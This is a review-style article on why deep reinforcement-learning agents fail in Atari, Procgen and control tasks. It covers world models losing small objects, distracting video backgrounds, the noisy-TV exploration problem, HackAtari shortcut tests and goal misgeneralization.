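Small objects have caused trouble since early work on world models for Atari. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) lists very small but important objects as the most common cause of failure. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, for example, bullets tended to disappear from the predicted images. But small objects were not always lost, since the same method sometimes predicted every pixel of Pong and Breakout correctly, and it reached the maximum score in Pong.

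Whether a model keeps a small object seems to depend on how much else it has to draw. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest model often left the ball out of imagined games of Breakout and played the game badly. It kept the ball in Pong, which has no coloured bricks, and played well. A larger model kept the ball in most imagined frames of Breakout. These results fit the arithmetic, but they rest on inspecting sample images from two games.

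*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a more direct test, in which a trained Pong agent played from reconstructed images instead of real ones. The agent scored much lower with an ordinary reconstruction network than with one whose loss gave extra weight to the pixels that influenced the agent. The policy was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the images.

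Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues measured what information DreamerV3's internal state held by training a separate classifier on it. In their simple test environment, actions changed an object's colour, size and shape. When the object stayed in one place on a plain background, the classifier identified its shape every time, even after DreamerV3 had predicted 15 steps ahead without a new image. When the object jumped to a random position at each step, accuracy after 15 steps fell to 68 per cent. When the background also showed random video frames, accuracy fell to 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

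In a version with a large and a small object, the classifier identified the small object's shape only 40 per cent of the time, even while that object was on the screen. In another version, it identified the background, one of 20, 82 per cent of the time, although the background was useless for prediction. These results strongly suggest that DreamerV3 stored irrelevant detail at the expense of the object. However, the rewards in this environment were random, so the reward error could not help preserve the object, whereas in a real game it might.

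### Strong agents with weak models

An agent can play well even if its world model often loses the ball. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents, froze their trained world models, and trained a new policy entirely inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game. The first two columns of results in the table compare the original agents' scores with those of the new policies, on Pong's scale of −21 to 21.

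| World model | Original agent | New policy in its frozen model | New model, ordinary loss | New model, extra ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In imagined games, the ball sometimes vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off the paddle. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents coped because their world models kept learning from new games. Such a model needs to be accurate only in the situations that the current policy meets. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Freezing them harmed DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, affected TWISTER less and did not harm Simulus, so the explanation is incomplete.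 The gap between original and new policies also appeared outside Pong. For each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

For the last two columns, they trained new models on one fixed recording of Pong, with and without an extra loss for the ball:

Σ m(x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

Here x is a pixel's real value, x̂ is its predicted value, and m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the average error over the ball alone, so it does not shrink with the ball's size. If the ordinary loss is an average over the whole image, leaving out a white four-pixel ball adds about 0.001 to it. With a weight of 0.1, the extra loss adds 0.1, about a hundred times as much.

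The extra loss improved the average score by 6 to 12 points in four of the five models. Those gains may be somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the loss using the same test they reported, with only three models per setting. The best policy still lost to Pong's built-in opponent on average. The fifth model, STORM, did not improve, mainly because its imagined paddle did not respond properly to actions, a problem that a better picture of the ball cannot fix.

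### Choosing what to reconstruct

The ball loss requires someone to decide in advance that the ball matters. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids this by covering parts of the image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. The world model then gives more weight to the parts that changed the action, and a second loss penalises reconstructions that would lead to a different action. This deliberately sacrifices accuracy in the rest of the image. The method also depends on a controller that already responds to the right things, so it cannot correct one that ignores an important object.

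Other methods change the model's input. *TaskSense* (2026) filters the image for relevance before encoding it, and *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds features of objects that people have labelled in a few frames.

StarWM, which Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues built on DreamerV3, learns where to look without labels. It divides the image into an 8×8 grid of features and uses attention to select the cells that enter the world model. A separate network reconstructs the rest of the image, and the agent discards that network's output when it imagines the future. Two tasks train the attention. Identifying the agent's action from two consecutive images favours things the agent controls, and distinguishing the next image from a randomly chosen one favours things that stay consistent over time. Reconstruction errors cannot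 alter the attention, so it does not select a large background merely because it covers many pixels.

### Natural video behind the game

Backgrounds can also harm agents that do not reconstruct images. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black pixels in 16 Atari games with videos of moving cars. They trained four agents without world models (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR) on the original and altered games. Performance barely fell in some games but collapsed in others.

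Agents also played four games with a background of random noise. They generally did best with a black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, ACKTR and PPO did almost as well with noise as without it but much worse with video. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms learned a good policy with noise or video.

Convolutional filters may explain why video was usually worse than independent noise. A filter that averages an 8×8 patch over four images combines 256 values, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 16. Neighbouring pixels in a video tend to change together, so averaging removes much less of their variation. Some of the harm may be unrelated to the agent's assumptions, because a grey ball in front of a grey car is hard for anyone to see.

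An agent that scores well despite a distracting background has not necessarily learned to ignore it. Zhang, Wu and Pineau also put videos into four simulated walking and swimming tasks, and performance hardly changed. They then replaced the entire observation with random noise, and PPO and A2C learned policies just as good as before. The agents had learned movements that worked without using the observation, so the tasks could not test perception.

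### Distractors in training and at test time

The agents in those experiments trained with the distracting videos. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) compared agents trained with distractions to agents that first met them at test time (zero-shot). It used six simulated control tasks with a maximum return of 1,000 and varied the colours, the camera position and the background. The agents used one of two algorithms, SAC or QT-Opt, with or without random cropping of the training images. Without distractions, the best combination averaged 836 and SAC without cropping averaged only 265, so cropping mattered even in the plain environment.

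| Distraction | Change that halved the best agents' scores in a zero-shot test | Effect of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Up to 60% of the full range in each colour channel | Little improvement |
| Camera | Angles up to 18 degrees, and distances from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original | Some improvement |
| Background | A video blended in at less than 10% strength | Large improvement, but only up to a point |

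In the zero-shot test, blending a faint video into the background halved the score, even though the original background still made up more than 90 per cent of the blend. The policy had evidently learned to depend on a background that never changed. Training with videos helped a great deal, which confirms that much of the failure came from this learned assumption, but it did not fix the problem completely. As the number of training videos grew, agents did worse on those videos, while their scores on new ones rose and then levelled off, so more examples did not teach the agents to ignore backgrounds in general.

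Agents trained with moving cameras and backgrounds performed better than agents trained with cameras and backgrounds that stayed fixed for a whole episode. Stone and colleagues suggest that movement exposes the agent to more variety. In zero-shot tests, whether the distraction moved made no difference.

Combined distractions also lowered agents' scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. By that calculation, an agent that kept 80 per cent of its score under each of three distractions would keep 51 per cent under all three. Testing one distraction at a time can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is. Current methods did badly even on the easiest combination. However, the agents trained for 500,000 steps, and longer training might have helped those that trained with distractions.

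### Recent results with video backgrounds

In 2026, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues tested newer agents on six similar tasks with videos in both training and evaluation. In one version the video played normally, and in the other each step showed a random frame from it. The table gives the average of the six mean returns, again out of 1,000.

| Agent | Plain background | Normal video | Random frames |
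|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | Not reported | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward | Not reported | 538 | 542 |

DreamerV3 scored only a fifth as much with normal video as it did on plain backgrounds, despite training three times as long. Of these four agents, R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct images, did best with normal video but worst with random frames. Its training objective benefits from images that change smoothly, so it stopped working when the frames were random.

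StarWM did reasonably well in both versions, but each of its two attention signals has a weakness. The first, inferring the agent's action, doesn't require attending to a target the agent cannot move. The second favors whatever changes little from one image to the next, so it can preserve such a target but also a smoothly playing video. In Reacher, where the target stays still, StarWM scored 690 with random frames but only 391 with normal video. Training the attention to predict reward as well raised the score with normal video to 789.

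Reward did not solve every such problem. In another task, the agent swings a cup to catch a ball on a string. StarWM scored 948 on a plain background and 98 with random frames. Adding reward raised the score with random frames to only 303. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues describe this as recovery, but it is still about two thirds below the plain-background score. The ball is small and moves only when the cup pulls it, and the agent earns no reward until it catches the ball.

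Halving the height and width of a simulated walker also reduced StarWM's return with random frames, from about 850 to 350. Each attention cell covers 8×8 pixels, so a four-pixel ball would fill only a sixteenth of one. A finer grid might help but would need more computation. The results for each setting are averages of only three runs. The agents also trained and played with the same 100 clips, so the experiments do not show how StarWM would cope with new backgrounds.

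### Rewarding surprise

World models treat unpredictable detail as something to explain. Some exploration methods go further and pay the agent to find it. When rewards are rare, a designer can add a bonus for reaching situations that the agent cannot yet predict:

r + η‖f(s′) − f̂(s, a)‖²

Here r is the ordinary reward, f(s′) is a list of features of the next observation, f̂(s, a) is the agent's prediction of them, and η sets the size of the bonus. The prediction should be poor in an unfamiliar room and improve as the agent explores it, so the bonus should shrink and the agent should move on.

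Randomness prevents the bonus from fading. For a given situation and action, the expected squared error is

‖average of f(s′) − f̂(s, a)‖² + variance of f(s′)

Training can reduce the first part to zero by making the prediction equal to the average, but it cannot reduce the second part, which comes from the environment.

Suppose a television shows 1,000 pixels that turn black or white at random. The best prediction is grey everywhere, with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, so the agent receives a bonus of 250 at every step, however long it watches. Suppose a new room gives a bonus of 800 on the first visit, and the bonus halves on each later visit. By the third visit it is 200, less than the television gives in one step. The room's bonuses can never total more than 1,600, and the agent receives more than that from seven steps of watching the television.

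Burda, Edwards and colleagues built this "noisy TV" in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They had not noticed the problem in ordinary games, so they put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal as well as the bonus for prediction error. The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

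Otherwise deterministic games can contain similar distractions. With sticky actions, for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a cliff cannot predict whether it will stop in time. Even the best possible predictor would make errors there, so the agent would keep receiving a bonus for standing at the edge and trying.

### Repairs, and the noise that defeats them

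One repair is to have the agent predict only features that help to identify its own action. These features can exclude leaves moving in the wind, because their movement doesn't depend on what the agent did. The repair fails with the television in the maze, because the agent changes the picture by pressing the button. Burda and colleagues found that the television also slowed an agent that used such features.

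*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* introduced a way to reward exploration without predicting what happens next. A network with fixed random weights converts the current image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The agent's exploration bonus is the second network's error. An image always produces the same list, so a television with 20 channels stops producing a bonus once the second network has learned all 20. This method exceeded average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

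A screen of random static is harder for the second network. A screen of 1,000 black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The bonus disappears only if the network learns enough from earlier patterns to give the right answer for new ones.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed rewarding disagreement instead in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019). The agent trains several predictors and receives a bonus when their predictions differ. With random static, all of them eventually learn to predict grey, so they agree and the bonus vanishes even though every prediction is wrong. An endless film could still keep the agent watching, because the predictors would not have had time to learn each new scene.

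All of these methods must distinguish what the agent has not yet learned from what it cannot or need not learn. An agent cannot tell from observations alone whether something predictable matters. A moving car is irrelevant in the background of a Pong game but important to an agent crossing a road. Reward can provide that information, but exploration bonuses are most useful when reward is rare.

### Separating perception from learning

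An agent may score low because it cannot find the important objects, or because it finds them but fails to learn what to do. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes in the 16 Procgen games in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*. They trained PPO agents on 500 levels of each game and measured performance on new levels throughout training.

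To measure perceptual difficulty, researchers trained agents on three versions of the images: the ordinary screen, a version that mainly separated objects from the background, and a version that gave every kind of object its own label. The perceptual score was the average relative improvement from the ordinary screen to the two simplified versions, so a high score meant that the ordinary images had been holding the agent back.

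The test of how hard it was to learn from reward gave every agent the labelled images but made rewards less reliable. Each reward arrived with probability p and was multiplied by 1/p. With p = 0.25, a reward of 10 became a reward of 40 that arrived a quarter of the time. Its average was still 10, so the best policy did not change, but its standard deviation was about 17. The learning score was the average change in performance as p fell from 1 to 0.25.

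| | Easier to learn from reward | Harder to learn from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to perceive | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| Harder to perceive | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, Coinrun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

Half of the games were therefore relatively hard to perceive, and only one of those was also hard to learn. PPG, a stronger algorithm than PPO, produced similar scores, so the pattern was not specific to one algorithm.

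Govindarajan and colleagues then tested whether the perceptual scores predicted which agents would benefit from a better visual system. They trained a network to find objects from their motion in seven of the games and added its output to the agent's images. In the three games they had classed as hard to perceive, performance improved by 29 per cent (Starpilot), 71 per cent (Dodgeball) and more than 3,000 per cent (Climber). In the four easier games, results ranged from a 38 per cent improvement in Bigfish to a loss of more than 100 per cent in Leaper, where the agent needs colours that the new network did not preserve. The rank correlation between perceptual score and improvement was 0.79 across the seven games. That is encouraging for such a small set, though Bigfish improved more than Starpilot despite being rated easier to perceive.

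CLIP, a general image-recognition network trained on 400 million captioned images, did not help agents learn better or faster. Features that describe photographs well may not distinguish the particular objects an agent needs to recognize in a game.

The perceptual score also depends on how the experimenter labels the objects. In Plunder, the player must shoot ships that match a picture on the screen. The labelled images gave the enemy ships and the picture the same label, so the agent didn't have to locate the ships or work out which ones matched. A high perceptual score therefore shows that these particular labels helped, but not which part of perception had been difficult.

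Despite its name, the learning score measures only sensitivity to unreliable rewards. An agent gets a low score if it succeeds at every value of p or fails at every value. Heist had a low score, yet agents improved when Govindarajan and colleagues gave them extra rewards for collecting keys and opening doors. A game can be hard to learn because it requires a long sequence of correct actions, even if making its rewards less reliable changes little.

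## Cues and layouts learned from the training environment

An agent that sees every object clearly and plays a game well may still have learned a shortcut. If two features of the game always change together in training, the agent's score will not show which one it relies on until a test separates them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the opponent follows a simple rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and the paddle is much larger than the ball. An agent can learn to return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle.

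A simplified calculation shows why training might favour this shortcut. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height as

w₁b + w₂(3p)

where b is the ball's height, p is the paddle's height, and the factor of 3 represents the stronger signal from the larger object. If the paddle follows the ball exactly, p = b, and every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 gives a perfect estimate. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, changes each weight in proportion to its input. Starting from zero, it increases w₂ three times as fast as w₁ and stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. Nine tenths of the estimate then comes from the paddle.

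This estimate works until the paddle stops following the ball. If the paddle freezes at a height of 30 while the ball is at 70, the estimate is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34, and the agent misses.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, because the opponent has less time to get into position. But DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, while random play scores about −21. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6, so some agents depended on the opponent more than others.

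### Earlier tests with altered games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) moved the paddle in Breakout and found that an agent trained on the ordinary layout played much worse. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN on the alternative modes and difficulty settings that Atari's programmers had built into the games. DQN transferred poorly, although standard methods of preventing overfitting helped.

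In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) put trained agents in situations slightly off their usual path, without changing the rules. The agents chose badly, even though the researchers had not selected the situations to be difficult.

Many of the altered games were harder than the originals, so a lower score could reflect only the extra difficulty. Blüml and colleagues wanted changes that would leave a person's score the same or raise it.

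### How HackAtari changes a game

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues changed the games by editing the console's working memory. For the Pong test, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's height with its previous value. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of at least 33 games. Editing memory barely increases the running time, but it can change only what the game stores there.

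They tested six agents that learn from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with a frame skip of 4 and sticky actions, and received no training on the variations. Each result covers 30 episodes and is an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The table gives scores before and after the change for some of the games.

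| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
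| Boxing: red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Bank Heist: two extra police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

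People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Across the wider set of variations, its average score still stayed above that of expert human players.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. It states that 160 people completed the study and that the analysis included 128 of them, but elsewhere it mentions 134. It also gives the number of variations for the agents as both 30 and 32, though the full list has 32. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result.

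### Whether the games became easier

Blüml and colleagues measured the effect of each change as

100 × [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

By this formula, DQN lost 86 per cent in Pong and people gained 55 per cent. The percentages don't show how badly people played before the change. After it, they scored only about 3 points more than DQN, and both lost by wide margins. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score but still scored seven times as many points as people did.

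In Boxing, people did worse than random play in both versions, as random play scored between 1 and 2. Their score rose from −2.8 to −0.9, for which the formula gives an improvement of about 53 per cent. This result is not evidence that people can transfer a skill to the changed game, because they had not acquired any skill at Boxing.

Changing a game can also alter how many points it awards. In the variation of Asterix, random play scored more than nine times as much as in the original. People's scores rose 15-fold, but probably mostly because the game awarded more points. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 in the variation. Under the formula, this counts as a loss of more than half, so Bowling appears to be one of the 10 games on which IMPALA failed.

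Everyone also played the original game first, so they had 25 to 30 minutes of practice before the variation. Some of the improvement may have come from that practice, although tiredness may have made them play worse. Comparing them with a second group that played the original game throughout would have measured these effects.

These problems do not explain the clearest cases. When the cars in Freeway stopped, people doubled their score (95 per cent confidence intervals of 12 to 22 before and 32 to 39 after), while DQN stopped scoring. The intervals for people's scores also do not overlap in Kangaroo, River Raid, Seaquest, Asterix and Bowling, but they do in the other nine games. Because the same people played both versions, the overlap does not rule out an improvement, but it makes the size of any change uncertain.

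### From failure to shortcut

Blüml and colleagues infer from these results that agents consistently learn shortcuts. They argue that if a person finds the changed game easier but the agent fails, the agent cannot have learned the skills the game requires.

This inference depends on each player's prior experience. People know from a lifetime around moving and stationary objects that a parked car will not run them over, while the agents had encountered only one version of one game. Dubey and colleagues found with their redrawn platform game that people rely heavily on such prior knowledge. The comparison shows that an agent's policy transfers less well than a person's, but the cause may be the agent's narrow experience rather than a flaw in how it learns.

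A change that makes a game easier can also take it outside the agent's training data. In ordinary Pong, the agent never saw the ball approaching from one height while the opponent's paddle stayed at another. Even a network that had learned to track the ball might respond unpredictably to such an image. Blüml and colleagues point out that a failure in a harder game may come from poor adaptation rather than from a shortcut, and so may a failure in an easier one.

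A sharper experiment would hold the ball still and move only the opponent's paddle. If the agent's paddle followed the opponent's up and down, that would be good evidence for the shortcut. Erratic movement would suggest a more general weakness with unfamiliar images.

Two versions of Freeway show why a fall in score is hard to interpret. PPO scored 8 when all the cars stopped and 39 when they stopped at the edge of the screen. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 and 11, so no single shortcut common to all agents explains both results.

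Some of the changes removed information that the agent needed. In Boxing, an agent has to know which boxer it controls, and during training its boxer was always the same colour. If the colour changes, a person can press a button and see which boxer moves, but an agent that has never needed to check may have no way to recover. Still, it is hard to call the boxer's colour irrelevant to the task.

In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the shields sideways by one pixel, which is about half a pixel after the image shrinks to 84×84. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, though PPO's did not fall. In River Raid, changing the colours cut DQN's score from 14,030 to 439, well below the 1,476 points of random play. An agent that does worse than random play is consistently choosing actions that are wrong for the new picture, not just missing information.

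### Rewriting the games

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with HackAtari, removed HackAtari's main technical limit by rewriting more than 45 games. Researchers can now change any rule or picture in the source code. HackAtari can remove the monkeys in Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders, because the original game does not keep the ladders' positions in memory.

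PPO agents were trained on 15 of the rewritten games, including Pong, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, then tested on modified versions without further training. Their performance fell under most of the modifications and rarely improved. Each result came from three independently trained agents, each tested for ten episodes.

This confirms that HackAtari's results do not depend on editing memory, but it does not show how many of the failures came from shortcuts. The modifications include changes to reward as well as appearance. In one version of Bank Heist, the player loses 500 points for blowing up a police car. A policy trained to blow them up will lose points, and so would a person who had not been told about the new rule. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting each kind separately.

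The agents also trained for a fifth as long as HackAtari's, at 10 million decisions, or 40 million frames. Unlike HackAtari's, they trained without sticky actions, which may have made exact sequences easier to learn. The rewritten games are also not perfect copies of the originals. Delfosse and colleagues compared learning curves and had people play both versions side by side, but they did not expect a policy trained on one version to work on the other, because small differences in timing or random numbers can break it.

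The rewritten games run on the same graphics processor as the agent, and PPO took 32 minutes on average to make 100 million decisions from pixels. At that speed, an experimenter could both test an agent zero-shot on each modified game and retrain it on that game, which would help identify which failures came from learned assumptions. The published tests do not include retraining.

### What attention maps can show

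An attention map, or saliency map, estimates how much each pixel influenced a network's output, but it may not reveal a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues note that maps of PPO agents playing Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agents appear to follow the game as a person would. The maps do not show that the agents use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball.

Maps of which pixels influence an agent are more useful when an experiment tests what they suggest. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) added up the influence of all the pixels in each object and tracked the totals during training. In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms all learned early on to attend to the ball and the paddle. Later, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the attention in DQN and its variant QR-DQN,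 compared with about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost their entire score, while A2C and PPO played as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall made no difference to any of the four. The experiment used ten agents per algorithm, so it is good evidence that the dependence seen in the maps was real, although it was not visible in the agents' ordinary scores.

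HackAtari reports different results for the same game. When Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks red, DQN's score rose from 123 to 144. The top rows in Breakout are already red, so the new colour may have been familiar enough not to lower the score. The two sets of agents also came from different training runs. An agent can evidently depend on brick colour without failing under every change of colour.

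Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agent received images and the positions of its joints. When the buttons never moved, it attended more to its joints than to the images, presumably because it could learn where to reach without looking at the buttons. Agents trained with buttons in changing positions attended significantly more to the buttons. However, Beylier and colleagues did not test the agents trained with fixed buttons on moving ones, so the experiment does not show that those agents would fail when the buttons moved.

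### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that fails in a changed environment may have lost the ability to act, or it may be skilfully pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way.

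In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. In the test, an agent would score zero whether it ran past the coin or fell into the first pit. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter has to record what the agent does, such as how often it reaches the end without the coin.

Blüml and colleagues describe a similar problem in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her baby. Agents learned to prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the baby. PPO scored 13,525 this way, more than four times the score of a professional human tester, but scored zero once the enemies were gone.

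This case differs from CoinRun because the game awards points for punching monkeys. An agent that stays and fights is earning the reward it was trained on, even if the game's designers intended something else. The zero in the variation is also ambiguous. The agent may be able to climb but wait for monkeys instead, or it may never have learned to climb. Starting it halfway up the screen, or removing the points for punching and training it a little more, would help distinguish these explanations.

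Reward can also mislead an agent when nothing changes after training. Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with two balls. The first followed the usual scoring rules, and the second earned a reward each time the agent hit it. When the agents could reach only one ball, they usually chose the second. In another version the second ball earned no reward, but the agents still paid attention to it and sometimes chased it. This is closer to a learned mistake than to the pursuit of points in Kangaroo.

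### Uncertainty that training hides

An agent trained on only a few levels may also be unable to tell which actions suit a new one, even if the screen shows everything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty makes the new level partially observable to the agent. The hidden part of the state is the identity of the level.

Suppose each level has two doors, and one leads to the exit. If the agent picks the wrong door, it returns to the start and can try again. After enough training, the agent recognises every training level and always picks the correct door. A new level looks 60 per cent like the training levels where the left door was correct.

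| Policy on the new level | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 1 in 60% of levels, never succeeds in the rest |
| Choose at random each time, left with probability 0.55 | 1.98 |
| Try left, remember the result, then try right | 1.4 |

Training on known levels favours the first policy, because hesitating or choosing at random only wastes time when the agent has already learned the answer. On a new level, the first policy does worst, while the other two succeed every time. The policy with memory does best because it can use information from its first failure.

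In HackAtari, each agent had trained on a single version of its game, so it had never been rewarded for trying something else when its usual behaviour stopped working. This may explain why some agents repeat a useless action indefinitely after a small change. Ghosh and colleagues trained several linked policies on different subsets of levels, so that each would encounter levels that the others had trained on but it had not. This improved performance on new Procgen levels.

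Training on more levels also reduces the uncertainty directly, but the number required can be large. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents in some Procgen games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones.

### Varying the training environment

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to break the link between the cue and the right action during training. **Domain randomisation** does this by randomly changing properties of a simulation, such as colours, textures and lighting. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in unrealistic simulated images with random textures. The network then located real objects accurately enough for a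 robot to grasp them. Later robot policies have still learned other shortcuts.

The simplified Pong agent shows how much variation might be necessary. Suppose the opponent moves independently of the ball in a fraction q of training, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are each spread evenly between 0 and 100. If a share s of the agent's estimate comes from the paddle, the average squared error is about 1,667qs². For any q above zero, this error is lowest when s is zero, so the agent does best to rely only on the ball even if such variation is rare. But the error that pushes the agent towards the ball is proportional to q. With s = 0.9, the error is 675 if the opponent moves independently half the time and only 14 if it does so 1 per cent of the time. Other errors in training can easily outweigh an error of 14.

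Randomisation helps only if it changes the cue the agent uses. Random colours would not have removed the shortcut in Pong, because the paddle follows the ball just as closely whatever its colour. CoinRun generated its levels at random but never varied where the coin was. A designer therefore has to anticipate the shortcut, and even then the agent may find another. Ye and colleagues' agents, for example, used the avatar's picture to undo the rotation of the map.

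Variation can also make the task much harder to learn. The simulated arm trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons, but it averaged −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for the arm trained with fixed buttons. Longer training might have closed some of the gap.

Training in the conditions of the test is not always best either. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the way a game responds to the agent's actions. In some cases, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained with it. They found the same effect when they changed the behaviour of the ghosts in Pac-Man and the opponent's paddle in Pong. A plausible reason is that agents learn more easily which actions lead to reward when the game has no noise, and this advantage can outweigh their lack of practice with noise. The effect appears only under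 certain conditions, so it does not contradict the case for varied training, but experimenters should compare training with and without variation rather than assume that more variation will help.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Another approach removes many visual cues before the agent can learn them. An object-based agent receives a description of the objects on the screen, such as their types and positions, or an image from which a program has removed everything else. Blüml and colleagues compared several such agents with an ordinary PPO agent. The table includes two of them, which also used PPO. One received images with the background blanked out, and the other received masks that showed only where the objects were.

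| Game | Ordinary pixels | Background removed | Object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 391 | 216 | 259 |
| – red paddle and ball | 4 | 99 | 256 |
| River Raid | 16,186 | 7,948 | 7,958 |
| – different colours | 368 | 7,638 | 7,850 |
| Pong | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| – opponent freezes | −15 | 12 | 12 |
| Boxing | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| – boxers swap positions | 57 | −53 | −65 |
| Freeway | 31 | 33 | 33 |
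| – all cars stop | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | 13,525 | 112 | 8,425 |
| – no enemies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The masks made colour changes almost harmless because they contain no colour. Blanking the background was less effective in Breakout because the objects kept their new colours. Both agents also coped much better with the frozen opponent in Pong. They scored far less than ordinary PPO on the original River Raid, but they had trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the input format may not be the cause.

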